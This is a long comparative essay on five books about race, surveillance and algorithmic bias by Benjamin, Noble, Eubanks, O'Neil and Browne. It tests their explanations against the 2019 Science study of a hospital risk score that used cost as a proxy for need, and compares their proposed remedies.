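# Ruha Benjamin's "New Jim Code" compared with the work of Safiya Noble, Virginia Eubanks, Cathy O'Neil and Simone Browne

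## What does each of the five books argue, and from what evidence?

The five books, published between 2015 and 2019, are about technologies that seem neutral but treat people unequally. Simone Browne's *Dark Matters* (2015) is a history of the surveillance of Black people. Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016) is a mathematician's attack on bad scoring models. Virginia Eubanks's *Automating Inequality* (2018) is about welfare agencies, and Safiya Noble's *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018) is about Google. Ruha Benjamin's *Race After Technology* (2019) named the problem the "New Jim Code". Reviewers tend to group the books together. Longworth, in the journal *Science & Technology Studies*, discusses Benjamin alongside Eubanks, Noble and O'Neil, and Luchs, in *From biased robots to race as technology*, adds Browne. But the five use very different evidence, which limits what each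 of them can prove.

### The terms the books share

A scoring algorithm is a set of instructions that turns facts about a person into a number, which an official or a company uses to decide who gets the loan, the job interview or the visit from the police. Sometimes an expert writes the rule by hand, but often programmers fit it to training data, past examples in which the program finds a pattern to apply to new cases. Prejudice in the examples tends to appear in the scores. In *The New Jim Code*, the introduction to her book, Benjamin cites computer scientists at Princeton who tested a popular program trained on human writing from the web. It associated White-sounding names with pleasant words and Black-sounding names with unpleasant ones.

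People who design a score can seldom measure what they care about directly, so they use a proxy, a measured quantity that stands in for it. UXmatters' *Book Review* (2020) cites O'Neil's example of an employer who treats a job applicant's credit score as a sign of work ethic or trustworthiness. A proxy can also reintroduce a factor that a rule officially excludes. Benjamin gives an example that involves no computer. Some Republican-controlled states wanted to make people work in return for Medicaid, the public health insurance for the poor, but to exempt areas of high unemployment. The exemption did not mention race, but most Black city-dwellers would not have qualified, because wealthier suburbs nearby lower the unemployment rate for the whole area. Poor White people in the countryside would have qualified. Benjamin writes that in a country as segregated as the United States, "geography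 is a reliable proxy ...".

Benjamin's phrase "New Jim Code" builds on Michelle Alexander's *The New Jim Crow*, a book about prisons that Benjamin cites in its 2012 edition. Jim Crow was a character in an 1832 minstrel show that mocked Black people, and the name later became shorthand for legal segregation in the American South, which Benjamin dates from the 1890s to the 1950s. Alexander argues that the prison system has built a "new racial caste system" without any law that names a race. The courts label someone a criminal, the label makes it legal to discriminate against that person, and the people who carry the label are disproportionately Black. Benjamin makes an argument with the same structure about software.

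### Old ledgers and new scores

Browne, who teaches African and African diaspora studies at the University of Texas at Austin, draws mostly on archives. In Greene's summary in *Digital Dark Matters*, Browne asks what would change if the history of surveillance began with the slave ship. Such histories often begin with the computer or with the attacks of 11 September 2001.

Browne's best source is the *Book of Negroes*. Between April and November 1783, as the defeated British prepared to leave New York, their officers recorded the names of about 3,000 formerly enslaved people who wanted passage to Canada or Europe. The entries listed appearance, destination and any previous owner, with remarks such as "stout labourer" or "nearly worn out". People fought to be included because it could lead to their freedom, and they brought certificates from a British general to support their claims. Those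 who failed stayed in New York or went back to an owner. Browne reads the ledger as the first government document to tie bodily marks to the right to travel between the United States and Canada, and as a database for later tracking the people in it. The same chapter covers the lantern laws of colonial New York, which required Black and Indigenous people to carry a light after dark so that others could see them.

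Browne disagrees with her own field about the Panopticon, the model prison designed by the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham. Its inmates can never tell whether a guard is watching, so they learn to police themselves. Michel Foucault made it the standard picture of modern power. Browne compares it with the plan of the slave ship *Brooks*, which shows captives packed in rows. She adds that Bentham sketched the prison during a journey on which he sailed with what he called "18 young negresses (slaves)". In her reading, self-discipline worked alongside open violence rather than replacing it, so a theory that starts from the prison alone leaves out the violence.

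A later chapter treats the branding of slaves as an early biometric, a way of identifying people by their bodies, and another brings the story up to airport screening. Greene finds the airport chapter the weakest because it drops the archives and stays in the present. Browne's name for the whole pattern is racializing surveillance: watching and recording people in ways that draw and enforce racial boundaries. (She pairs it with "dark sousveillance", the ways Black people have evaded and answered their watchers.)

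Archives like these can show that a practice is old, but not that the face scanner descends from the branding iron. Greene notes that the book does not depend on any direct line of technical development. He also notes that Browne raises many lines of inquiry without a sustained study of any one kind of surveillance. For the cases she picks, I think she establishes fairly securely that officials were sorting Black people by recorded bodily data long before anybody could automate the job.

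O'Neil took a PhD in mathematics at Harvard and worked as a hedge fund analyst, then left finance after the housing crash and joined Occupy Wall Street (Los Angeles Times, 2016). "Models are opinions embedded in mathematics," she writes, and she asks which of those opinions do harm. She calls a model a weapon of math destruction if it is opaque, damages the people it scores and can grow to a large scale. Opaque means that those people cannot see how the model works or even that it exists. Scale, in the passage that Leadership Library's *Weapons of Math Destruction* quotes, turns "local nuisances into tsunami forces". For example, a score that every firm buys can shut a person out of a whole trade, while a prejudiced manager can shut them out of only one firm.

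O'Neil's opening case comes from the public schools of Washington, D.C., where Michelle Rhee, who ran them, introduced a teacher assessment tool called IMPACT. The district fired the teachers in the bottom 2 per cent at the end of the 2009–10 school year, and another 5 per cent, 206 teachers, a year later. One of the 206 was Sarah Wysocki, who had taught fifth grade at MacFarland Middle School for two years and was highly regarded by her principal and her pupils' parents. But half of her evaluation came from a "value-added" model, which tries to estimate from pupils' test scores how much a teacher has added to their learning, and her score on it was very low. O'Neil acknowledges that the district had a reason to trust the score, since principals may protect their friends and bad teachers can seem good. Wysocki asked how her score had been calculated but could not find out.

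O'Neil calls an analysis of only 25 or 30 pupils "statistically unsound, even laughable", a line quoted in Actuarial Review's *The Darker Side of Data*. Suppose, for illustration, that luck alone makes each pupil's yearly gain vary with a standard deviation of 10 points. The average for a class of 25 then has a standard deviation of 10/√25, or 2 points, so a teacher's score will be more than 2 points off the true value in about one year out of three. If most teachers' true values differ by only a point or two, a cutoff at the bottom 5 per cent will catch many who were merely unlucky.

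Chance errors would matter less if somebody found them. O'Neil writes in her introduction that "statistical systems require feedback," according to CUNY's reading notes on *Weapons of Math Destruction*. An email filter gets feedback whenever a user rescues a good message from the spam folder. The Washington model got no comparable feedback, because the district fired the low scorers and never used their later work to correct the model. Every dismissal looked like a success because the district wanted to remove failing teachers and had come to treat a low score as proof of failure. Wysocki's single case doesn't show how many of the other 205 deserved to be fired. O'Neil's complaint is that the district couldn't tell either.

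### Inside the welfare office and the search page

Eubanks, a political scientist at the University at Albany, studies people who have little choice about giving up their data because they need public help. Her central concept is the digital poorhouse. She argues that American authorities have investigated and punished the poor since the 1820s, and that automated systems continue this work with better tools. Her evidence comes from three places, and *Coded prejudice*, Fine's (2018) joint review of Eubanks and Noble, gives the main figures.

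Indiana automated its decisions on who was eligible for benefits. The new system classed errors, including its own, as the applicant's "failure to cooperate", so a mistake at any stage could lead to a refusal. The state had also replaced the caseworkers who might have spotted mistakes and helped sick or bereaved applicants correct them. The system turned down a million applications over three years, but some of those refusals were correct. The rate of wrongful food-stamp denials, which rose from 1.5 to 12.2 per cent, is better evidence. A before-and-after comparison in one state cannot rule out other causes, such as a surge in applications, but the people wrongly refused were still entitled to help.

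Eubanks describes a different harm in Los Angeles, where thousands of homeless people answer intimate questions for a database so that an algorithm can rank them for help. Some 168 organisations have access to the database, and the police can get the personal data without a warrant. More than 50,000 people in the city remained homeless, so many had exposed their private lives without getting housing. Eubanks points out that homeowners who deduct mortgage interest from their taxes also take public money, yet nobody passes their private details to the police because of it. She makes a similar complaint about how families who use public services are treated in her third case, a model in Pittsburgh that predicts child abuse and neglect.

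Eubanks argues that automating caseworkers' decisions does not by itself make those decisions fair. She does not claim that caseworkers were fairer, and Fine notes that she acknowledges improvements over earlier systems. Benjamin, who uses Eubanks's book, points to the many studies showing that caseworkers discriminated against non-White applicants.

Noble, a scholar of information studies, was teaching at the University of California, Los Angeles, when her book came out. It opens with a Google search she made in September 2011, when she wanted ideas for entertaining her stepdaughter and nieces. She typed "black girls" and got a page full of pornography. When she repeated the search a year later, Google had suppressed the pornography.

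Noble thinks this fault, though since fixed, was systemic, and she cites other searches as evidence. A search for professors brought up rows of White men. Searches about Black teenage boys led towards criminal background checks, and a search on "black on white crimes" turned up white supremacist statistics ahead of accurate government ones. She does not accuse Google of racist intent, but she does not accept the defence that the results simply reflect what users want. She argues that people treat the search engine as a kind of public library, although it belongs to an advertising company whose ranking can favour lucrative clients, and an industry exists to push chosen pages towards the top. She calls digital decisions that reinforce inequality "technological redlining", after the old practice of refusing loans in Black neighbourhoods.

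Search results are difficult to use as evidence. Noble grants that any set of them soon becomes historical, and nobody can now rerun Google as it stood in September 2011. Because she chose the queries, they cannot show how common such results were across all searches. They do show that Google, which presented its ranking as a service to the user, was serving pornography to people looking up Black girls, and that it was able to stop. Noble infers the role of advertising from how the business works, since the ranking algorithm is proprietary.

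### Benjamin and the New Jim Code

Benjamin, a professor of African American studies at Princeton, wrote the last of the five books and had read the other four. In a note to her introduction, she lists Browne's "racializing surveillance", Eubanks's "digital poorhouse" and Noble's "technological redlining" among the "cousin concepts" of the New Jim Code. She doesn't list a concept from O'Neil, but she quotes with approval O'Neil's remark that racism is "the most slovenly of predictive models".

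Benjamin uses "the New Jim Code" to mean "new technologies that reflect and reproduce existing inequities" but that people promote and see as more objective or progressive than the discrimination of an earlier time. A tool that openly announced a racial purpose would not fit the definition, because it would lack this good reputation. The reputation makes these technologies hard to fight, and there is no obvious person to report, as there would be with a racist banker.

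California's gang database illustrates her point. An audit found that 87 per cent of the people listed were Black or Latino, and that it included babies under one, some recorded as "self-described gang members". Federal rules require records to be removed after five years, but some were not due for removal for more than a century.

To study such cases, she proposes race critical code studies, which combines science and technology studies (research on how social life shapes technical work) with critical race studies. She wants to ask both how race enters the making of a technology and what the technology does to people afterwards. She also calls race a technology, a tool that people built for sorting one another. She moves quickly through many short cases, from baby names to courtrooms to television comedy, and says she cares more about connections than comparisons. Longworth admires the synthesis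 but finds few new concepts in it beyond the New Jim Code, and notes that most of the examples are American. Luchs complains that the argument gets lost in a stream of illustrations. Both have a point, because much of the evidence is other people's research, and she uses the cases to illustrate a pattern without trying to measure how widespread it is.

Benjamin divides the New Jim Code into four forms, which Benjamin places on a spectrum from "most obvious to oblivious".

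*Engineered inequity* covers designs that explicitly work to amplify social hierarchies. Benjamin's lead example is Beauty AI, a 2016 beauty contest judged by software. Contestants sent in selfies without make-up, glasses or beards, and the program rated them on wrinkles, facial symmetry, skin colour, gender, age group, ethnicity and other measures. It had learned its standard of beauty from pictures that people had labelled. The contest drew over 6,000 entries from about 100 countries. Of the 44 winners, 38 were White, and only one had visibly dark skin.

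Press accounts of the contest disagree about the number of entries. Quartz's *When artificial intelligence judges a beauty contest, white people win* reports 600,000 entries and 36 White winners, while The Guardian supports Benjamin's figure of about 6,000 entries. The Guardian also reports that most contestants were White. This matters more than the discrepancy, because almost any judge would then have been likely to pick mostly White winners. It is more telling that only one winner had dark skin, since many people of colour had entered.

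It is also a slightly odd example of *engineered* inequity, since the organisers said they were dismayed by the result. Benjamin would presumably answer that they had told the software to look at skin colour and ethnicity, and that racism does not need malice. An insurance adjuster who feeds credit scores into a formula and is "just doing her job" can carry old injustices forward without any hostility. But that answer would fit the second form just as well. Benjamin half concedes this when she says that the differences between the forms come partly from marketing and mission statements.

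*Default discrimination*, the second form, arises when designers ignore social divisions and so reproduce them. A minor example is the Google Maps voice that told a driver in Brooklyn to turn on to "Malcolm Ten Boulevard", reading the X in Malcolm X as a Roman numeral. Predictive policing is a more serious one. The software uses records of past police work, which are most numerous where officers have patrolled most, and in American cities that often means Black neighbourhoods. It sends officers back to those areas, where their presence leads them to find more offences, and the new records appear to confirm the forecast. Benjamin suggests calling these programs "crime production algorithms". The loop resembles the one O'Neil describes in schools, except that the police software does receive new data, which its own forecasts have helped to produce. Benjamin makes a related argument about COMPAS,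 a score that courts use to predict reoffending.

*Coded exposure* concerns whom a technology makes visible, and on what terms. From the 1950s to the 1990s, Kodak supplied photographers with "Shirley cards", pictures of a White woman used to set the exposure, and darker faces came out too dark. Black parents objected to blurred school photographs of their children, but according to Benjamin, the industry took full notice only when makers of chocolate and wooden furniture complained that their products looked wrong. Better visibility could also do harm. Polaroid's ID-2 camera had a button that boosted the flash, and the authorities in apartheid South Africa used it to photograph Black people for the passbooks that restricted their movements. Benjamin then turns to a 2009 Hewlett-Packard webcam that followed White faces but stopped when someone with dark skin came into the frame. *Review of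 Dark Matters* (Lingel, 2016) points out that Browne closes *Dark Matters* with the same camera. Her history begins with lanterns.

The last form, *technological benevolence*, covers products that promise to fix bias or celebrate diversity. Luchs highlights Diversity, Inc., a company that helps other firms target advertising at particular ethnic groups. Its clients cannot legally collect data on race, so it predicts ethnicity from people's names. Because names alone are not accurate enough, it also uses where people live and their socioeconomic status. Its predictions therefore rely partly on neighbourhood boundaries created by segregation, and the company sells them as a way of recognising difference.

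## Where do the five agree, and how do they differ on what causes the harm?

In a 2019 talk at Data & Society, a research institute in New York, Benjamin said that the New Jim Code was directly related to "cousin concepts" by Browne, Eubanks, O'Neil and Noble, among others. (O'Neil, who is missing from the list in the book, made it on to this one.)

Most of the five agree that a reputation for objectivity protects a bad system. In her talk, Benjamin briefly defined the New Jim Code as a "combination of coded bias and imagined objectivity". Eubanks, in *Automating Inequality*, notes that supporters of automated welfare call the new tools "disruptive" and promise greater transparency, while she finds them "more evolution than revolution". Noble (2018), in *Algorithms of Oppression*, objects to a publicity campaign about sexist searches because it presented the search engine as a mirror of users'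 beliefs, which would put the blame on users and not on the company that ranks the pages.

They also agree that the harm can occur without a racist programmer. Full Stop's review of Benjamin highlights her reply to John McWhorter, who wrote in *Time* that machines cannot be racist because they have "neither brains nor intention". Benjamin answers that courtrooms, banks and emergency rooms have no brains either, and they often produce racist outcomes. Old inequality enters a program through the records it learns from and through designers' choices about what to measure. *Now to imagine a different world?* (Williams, 2020) quotes her describing racially divided postcodes as "the output of Jim Crow policies" and the input of New Jim Code practices.

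Browne fits this common argument less well than the others do. Nobody claimed that lantern laws and branding were neutral, because nobody then needed to hide the purpose of the surveillance. She makes the same argument as the others only when she discusses the present.

### What does the explaining

| Author | What explains the harm | Who stands at the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Browne | Slavery and the surveillance that upheld it | Black people |
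| O'Neil | Properties of the model: opacity, scale, damage | Everyone who gets a score |
| Eubanks | The management and punishment of poverty | Poor and working-class people |
| Noble | Advertising and monopoly, joined to racism and sexism | Black women and girls |
| Benjamin | Racism, with race itself as a technology | Black people above all, and other groups that racism marks out |

O'Neil's explanation of the harm would hold even in a country without racism, because a secret, unchecked score can ruin any teacher's career. She often finds that bad models hurt poor people and people of colour most, but she attributes the harm to how people build and use the models.

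Eubanks argues that the cause is older than the technology. She writes that digital tools "spring from punitive, moralistic views of poverty", and in a line quoted in Cyborgology's *Algorithms Everywhere* (2018), she traces them to the nation's "fear and hatred of the poor". She told CityLab (2018) that the digital poorhouse replaced "quite sophisticated but analog systems of control". Macmillan's *Automating Inequality* page shows how she differs from O'Neil: everybody lives under the new regime of data, but the harshest systems are aimed at the poor.

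In her introduction, Noble names capital, race and gender together as causes. De Gruyter Brill's summary of the book describes the commercial causes as private interests promoting certain sites and a few search engines having a near-monopoly. But an advertising monopoly alone would sell any search term to anyone, so racism and sexism are also needed to explain why pornographers did so well from the term "black girls".

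Some of these accounts can be true together, since O'Neil describes how a score goes wrong and the others ask why it goes wrong for particular people. But they differ on how much improving a tool would help. If a city bought a face scanner that was accurate for everyone, open to inspection and carefully checked, O'Neil would lose most of her grounds for objecting, while Browne would still ask whom the police were using it on.

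### Race as a tool

Reviewers often place Benjamin nearest to Browne and Noble. Williams sees race critical code studies as more clearly defining a "seam of recent work" that includes Browne and Noble, and Luchs, in *From biased robots to race as technology*, says that Benjamin builds on both. The grouping makes sense because all three treat racism as one of the causes of the technology, whereas O'Neil mostly discusses race as part of the technology's effects. Full Stop, however, groups Benjamin with O'Neil and Browne.

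Benjamin goes further than Browne or Noble by calling race itself a technology, an idea she takes partly from the media theorist Wendy Chun. In *Race and/as Technology; or, How to Do Things to Race* (2009), Chun wanted to move the discussion "from the what of race to the how of race". Scholars had long argued over whether race is biological or cultural, and Chun asked instead what people do with it.

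Chun takes an example from the historian Grace Elizabeth Hale. By the late nineteenth century, some Black passengers in the American South could afford to travel first class, and they wore better clothes than many White people owned. White travellers could no longer assume that race and class went together. Separate railway carriages restored the division between the races. Chun calls segregation "an important US racial technology" because it created sharp differences where none necessarily existed.

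Others have used the same phrase quite differently. Coleman (2009), in *Race as Technology*, suggests treating race like a hammer, separated from its history so that people can use it freely. Benjamin (2016), in *Innovating inequity*, keeps that history and asks how scientists and engineers still produce racial categories, often in the name of helping people.

One of Benjamin's cases, taken from the historian Lundy Braun, is the spirometer, an instrument that measures how much air the lungs can hold. Lung specialists long believed that racial groups differ in lung capacity, and the machine has a button for "race correction". In 1999 an insulation manufacturer facing claims from 15,000 asbestos workers relied on that belief to limit what it might owe. If doctors expect a Black worker to have a lower lung capacity to begin with, the worker has to lose more of it to count as disabled. The manufacturer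 used race as a tool, and Benjamin calls racism "productive" in this sense, because it produces things of value to some people while it wreaks havoc on others.

### One hospital algorithm, five readings

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (*Science*, October 2019), provides a single case on which to try the five explanations. The study examined software that selects patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people in the United States each year. The researchers had the program's inputs, its predictions, the quantity it was designed to predict, and data on the patients' later health. Outsiders almost never get this information.

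The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. A score above the 97th percentile put a patient forward for the programme automatically, and a score above the 55th prompted the patient's doctor to consider it. The software did not use race. It predicted the cost of each patient's care, and the hospital treated that prediction as a measure of need.

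The test for bias was whether Black and White patients with the same score were equally ill. If R is the score and H the number of chronic conditions, the average of H at a given R should be the same for both groups:

E[H | R, Black] = E[H | R, White]

Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Yet patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, whatever their race. Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, the health system spent $1,801 a year less on Black patients, so a program that forecast spending correctly was bound to rank a Black patient below an equally sick White one.

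The study's headline figure is that Black patients would rise from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent of those selected automatically if the hospital ranked patients by need. That figure comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. They also trained new programs on the hospital's data. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the top group when the program predicted total cost and 26.7 per cent when it predicted active chronic conditions. This second comparison is the better guide to what a change of proxy can do, because it comes from programs that actually ran.

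The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and got the same result. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a mix of health and cost but was otherwise unchanged. This reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84 per cent, so the choice of proxy was the immediate cause of the disparity.

Obermeyer and colleagues suggest two reasons why less money went to equally sick Black patients. Poverty keeps even insured people from getting care, through problems with transport, work or child care. Race can also matter directly, through discrimination or the relationship between doctor and patient. They cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a White doctor. But they do not estimate how much of the $1,801 spending gap comes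 from each cause, and the five authors would disagree about that.

Browne, O'Neil, Eubanks and Noble published their books before the study appeared. The readings that follow apply their ideas and are not their words.

O'Neil's account explains the immediate cause very well. The score was hidden from the people it ranked, used across the country, and harmful. The case also refines her point about feedback. The Society of Actuaries had compared the ten most widely used tools of this type, including this one, by how accurately they predicted cost, so developers had plenty of feedback, but about the wrong thing. This reading isn't specific to race and would apply to any group on whom hospitals spend too little.

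Eubanks would presumably start with poverty and with the shortage of places that makes a hospital rank its patients. That explanation fits this case awkwardly. Every patient in the sample had insurance, 71 per cent through commercial plans, so few resembled the people in her welfare offices. The doctors also kept the discretion that Indiana took away from its caseworkers, yet they made little difference. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who entered the programme, and would have made up 18.3 per cent if the hospital had chosen at random among people with similar scores.

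Noble would ask who was paying for the software. It serves the hospitals and insurers that buy it, much as a search engine serves its advertisers, by predicting the costs they want to control. Her concern with Black women also points to a gap in the study. Women made up 69 per cent of the Black sample, but the main results compare Black and White patients without separating the sexes.

Browne's history of surveillance is relevant to Black patients' trust in medicine. For forty years the US Public Health Service watched Black men with syphilis at Tuskegee without treating them. Obermeyer and colleagues mention research that traces some of Black patients' distrust of medicine to that study. People who avoid doctors cost less, so they score lower. Past surveillance could plausibly lower patients' scores today in this way, although nobody has measured how much of the gap it explains.

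Benjamin wrote about the algorithm in the same issue of *Science*. In *Assessing risk, automating racism*, she imagines Henrietta Lacks, a Black mother of five who went to Johns Hopkins Hospital in 1951 with what turned out to be cancer, being "digitally triaged", a phrase Benjamin credits to Eubanks. In this scenario, the tool underrates Lacks's illness because hospitals have spent less on Black patients, so the staff send her home and she dies. The real Lacks also died, after the hospital admitted her to its segregated ward. Benjamin argues that Jim Crow practices "feed" the New Jim Code because segregated and unequal care produced the kind of records that programs now learn from.

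She also objects to the researchers' language. They wrote that "something about the interactions" of Black patients with the health system leads to less use of care, and Benjamin says that something is racism, both structural and personal. In her view, Black patients do not cost less so much as they are "valued less", and the problem is an untrustworthy medical industry rather than patients' lack of trust.

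This goes beyond what the data can show. A spending gap of $1,801 would appear if doctors valued Black patients less, but also if more of those patients worked shifts that made appointments hard to keep. Benjamin could answer that racism produced the poverty as well. That is reasonable, but if "racism" covers both explanations, no split of the gap between them could count as evidence against her. She was also not quite right when she said in the Data & Society talk that Black people incur lower costs on average. In this sample they cost more, $8,442 a year against $7,540, because they were sicker. The shortfall appears only between people who are equally ill, so a hospital that compared plain averages would have missed it.

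### Intent, and what the four labels leave out

Benjamin argues that designers' indifference can do more harm than malice. She explained in the talk that audiences kept asking whether programmers meant to be racist, and that in early drafts she responded by saying intention did not matter at all. Her colleague Tamara Nopper objected that nobody can design a thing without intending something. Benjamin agreed, and she now looks for other intentions, especially the intention to make a profit. She also treats a designer's neglect of social conditions as a kind of priority.

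The revised view fits the hospital case better than the old one. The manufacturer meant to predict costs, and Obermeyer and colleagues call that a reasonable choice for a programme partly meant to save money. The revised view also moves Benjamin closer to Noble, whose explanation included commercial motives from the start. Sometimes people do intend to exclude. Benjamin recalls in her commentary that Facebook let housing advertisers exclude users by race, and that investigators who tested it with such advertisements got them approved within minutes.

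In *From biased robots to race as technology*, Luchs criticises Benjamin's framework for not distinguishing precisely between kinds of technology. Benjamin counts as a robot any machine that can perform a task, simple or complex, and she counts race as a technology, so it becomes difficult to say what would not be one. She also uses "race" broadly. Williams reports that Benjamin applies the New Jim Code to Aadhaar, India's national identity scheme, because people who cannot enrol may lose access to welfare and become "digital untouchables", which is an argument about caste. Chun's shift from what race is to what people do with it partly defends this breadth, since a study of how race is used does not need a theory of what race essentially is. But such a study still needs criteria for which kinds of sorting count as racial.

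The four forms of the New Jim Code also overlap, and naming the form does not reveal the cause of the harm. The hospital algorithm is default discrimination because it ignored race and so reproduced an old division, but it also resembles coded exposure because it hid Black patients' illness from the hospital. Neither label shows that the cost variable was at fault. The researchers found this by checking the scores against illness and then against spending.

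Benjamin said in her talk that sociologists like to sort the world into two-by-two tables, but that she avoids strict classification because she would rather connect things that seem unrelated, even though some readers tell her the result is "all over the place". For example, she uses a soap dispenser that fails to respond to dark skin, which is funny at first, to lead people towards the police's use of face recognition. *The Racist Roots of New Technology*, a review in The Nation, admires this approach and credits her with treating technologies as "vessels of history" instead of stopping at the technical reasons for a fault.

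That seems a good enough answer to the charge of overlap, because a set of tools can overlap and still be useful, but it doesn't help identify causes. The dispenser's sensor failed to register a hand. The hospital's software registered everything it received and predicted spending accurately, but spending was the wrong quantity to predict. Someone who knew both only as examples of the New Jim Code would have to examine each one to discover this difference.

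## What does each author want done, and what has been tried?

O'Neil wants many more audits to find out what is wrong with particular systems. In *Weapons of Math Destruction* she asks for tests of what a model actually does to the people it scores, and she founded a firm, O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing, to carry them out. She also wants data scientists to take an oath like the doctors' Hippocratic one, and lawmakers to extend older protections, such as Americans' right to see and correct their credit reports, to the newer scores that employers and lenders buy. The oath looks like the weakest of these proposals, because data scientists, unlike doctors, have no licence to lose if they behave badly.

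Eubanks wants to reach designers before they have built anything. She wants them to ask whether the tool would give poor people more control over their own lives, and whether anybody would tolerate it if the government used it on people who are not poor. The Los Angeles housing database fails the second test, since homeowners would never accept it as a condition of getting a tax deduction. An official with no technical training can ask both questions, which is an advantage over an audit. But an agency faces no penalty for skipping them, and Eubanks doesn't think better tools would be enough. Fine quotes her calling it a "fantasy" that an algorithm "will magically upend culture, policies, and institutions built over centuries". Her larger remedy is a political movement to end poverty, which would depend more on voters and legislatures than on engineers.

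Noble wants governments to regulate search companies and fund public alternatives to them. She imagines search results sorted by colour, with pornography in one colour and commerce in another, so that people could see what kind of result they were getting. She also wants technology companies to hire more people trained in the humanities. Fine suspects that more diverse leadership would work better, because a Black executive would be more likely to fight for the online image of Black people even when doing so costs the company money.

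Browne records what people did when no policy was going to help them, but she doesn't propose a policy programme of her own. "Sousveillance" means watching from below, and her "dark sousveillance" includes enslaved people forging passes and singing songs to warn of approaching slave patrols. Such tactics need no regulator or goodwill from designers, but they left the patrols in place.

### Benjamin's abolitionist tools

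The subtitle of *Race After Technology* refers to "abolitionist tools". In her 2019 talk at Data & Society, Benjamin said that these need not be hardware or software, and that she mostly means things communities already do to look after themselves. Abolition also involves building, since the movement she draws on wants to shift money from police and prisons to schools, jobs and mental health care.

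Her most concrete example is nonetheless an app, Appolition. Kortney Ziegler, a Black trans developer from Compton, proposed it as a way to turn people's spare change into bail money, which local organisations then post. By late 2019 the app had raised more than $137,000 and helped free at least 40 people. When an audience asked whether this simply gave the jails more money, Ziegler replied that the court returns the deposit at the end of a case, so the same money can free someone else.

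Promise, a start-up funded with millions of dollars from the rapper Jay-Z, also deals with people who are in jail because they cannot afford bail. It gets them out by tracking them through an app and GPS. Luchs, in *From biased robots to race as technology*, puts the cost at $17 a day, or about $510 a month. Investors call Promise a "decarceration" company. Benjamin calls it an example of the New Jim Code, dangerous because it looks like social improvement while making it easier to lock people up again.

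Promise's tracker leaves a defendant better off if the alternative was months in jail, and worse off if a judge would otherwise have released them without conditions. Benjamin gave no figures in the talk on how many people fall into each group, so her verdict rests on the company's purpose and who controls it. That is consistent with the rest of her argument, but it won't persuade a defendant who has to choose between the tracker and jail.

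Her best example of a system being stopped outright comes from St Paul, Minnesota. Several public agencies there, including the police and the schools, signed an agreement to collect and share data on young people, hoping to build tools to predict which of them were "at risk". In 2017 more than 20 local organisations formed the Stop the Cradle to Prison Algorithm Coalition, with support from the network Data for Black Lives. They fought the policy for over a year, and the city dissolved the agreement in favour of what it called a more community-led approach. Nobody can know how the tool would have performed, but the opponents objected to police and schools pooling children's records at all.

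Benjamin connects such campaigns with "informed refusal", her counterpart to the informed consent that researchers seek from their subjects. She takes the idea partly from the Indigenous scholars Audra Simpson and Kim TallBear, who don't publish things that outsiders could use against the people they interviewed. Employees can refuse too. Thousands at Google condemned its work on a Pentagon drone programme, and some at Microsoft opposed its contract with the US immigration enforcement agency. But Benjamin doesn't want to wait for conscientious engineers to change the industry.

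Some of Benjamin's tools are deliberately secret, and here she comes closest to Browne. She recalls that Frederick Douglass criticised White allies for publicising the escape routes from slavery, which he said turned the Underground Railroad into an "upperground" one. A modern group, Our Data Bodies, publishes a *Digital Defense Playbook* for people living under heavy data collection, and one of its members, Tawana Petty, says the team left out the strategies that matter most. Secrecy makes sense for people in danger, but it leaves outsiders unable to judge how well the hidden methods work. A listener at the talk pointed out that technology companies also demand exposure from others while hiding their own practices. Benjamin said she hadn't thought much about this and would like to.

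When asked about power, Benjamin starts with who decides what problem a technology should solve. That decision comes before anyone collects data, and she thinks "a very narrow slice of humanity" makes it. A parody she likes, the White Collar Early Warning System, shows how the choice of problem affects whom a technology targets. Its makers mapped the city blocks where financial crime is likely. They then worked on a program to recognise likely offenders, using the LinkedIn photographs of 7,000 corporate executives, and the average "criminal" face was White and male.

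Much of this last part of her argument comes from other people. *Race After Technology book review*, by a teacher of engineering students, notes that Benjamin's toolkit draws heavily on Eubanks's recommendations and on the principles of Design Justice, a movement to share power over design, and that Benjamin also praises people who audit algorithms. She takes the warning that "an app will not save us" from Noble. This warning is slightly at odds with Appolition, but Benjamin answers that the app would not count as an abolitionist tool without the community groups that were already doing the work.

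Benjamin's use of O'Neil is more surprising. Extracts in Whiki's *Benjamin 2019* include O'Neil's line, "Big Data processes codify the past. They do not invent the future." O'Neil adds that inventing the future takes moral imagination, which only humans can supply. Benjamin agrees, and concludes that developers should put "equity over efficiency, social good over market imperatives". Unlike O'Neil, she also wonders whether people should stop asking for liberatory designs and demand "just plain old liberation".

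### Repair or refuse?

In her remedies, O'Neil mostly assumes that someone will go on scoring people and should do it better. Eubanks and Benjamin are more willing to ask whether anyone should build scoring systems at all, and this is the main practical disagreement among the five. Benjamin's position is less absolute than her subtitle implies. Discussing the hospital algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues helped to correct, she made what she called "a both/and suggestion". She said the effort to get the technology right was "perfectly fine" on one level, but complained that it narrows people's attention. A better score does not change how insurance works or what medical schools teach, and she worries that people will be too pleased with the fix to go on to the rest.

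The idea is easy to agree with but harder to apply, because Benjamin gives no rule for telling when to repair a system and when to drop it. Repair makes sense for a hospital with too few places, which has to choose patients somehow. Without the software, it would have to rely on doctors' judgement or a queue, which may be no fairer. No child in St Paul was waiting for a prediction, so the city could simply drop it. Eubanks's second question helps somewhat, because middle-class parents in St Paul would hardly have tolerated the police reading their children's school files.

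Longworth warns that readers drawn in by the subtitle may be disappointed. Benjamin describes good projects, recommends anti-oppressive values and suggests audits, but she stops short of general recommendations. He also defends her by arguing that the New Jim Code is a "shapeshifter", so people will have to fit each solution to the form it takes at the time. This is partly right, since a list of fixes for the software of 2019 would look dated by now. But it doesn't fully excuse the gap, because Eubanks's questions are general enough for an agency to ask about any new system when a vendor proposes it.

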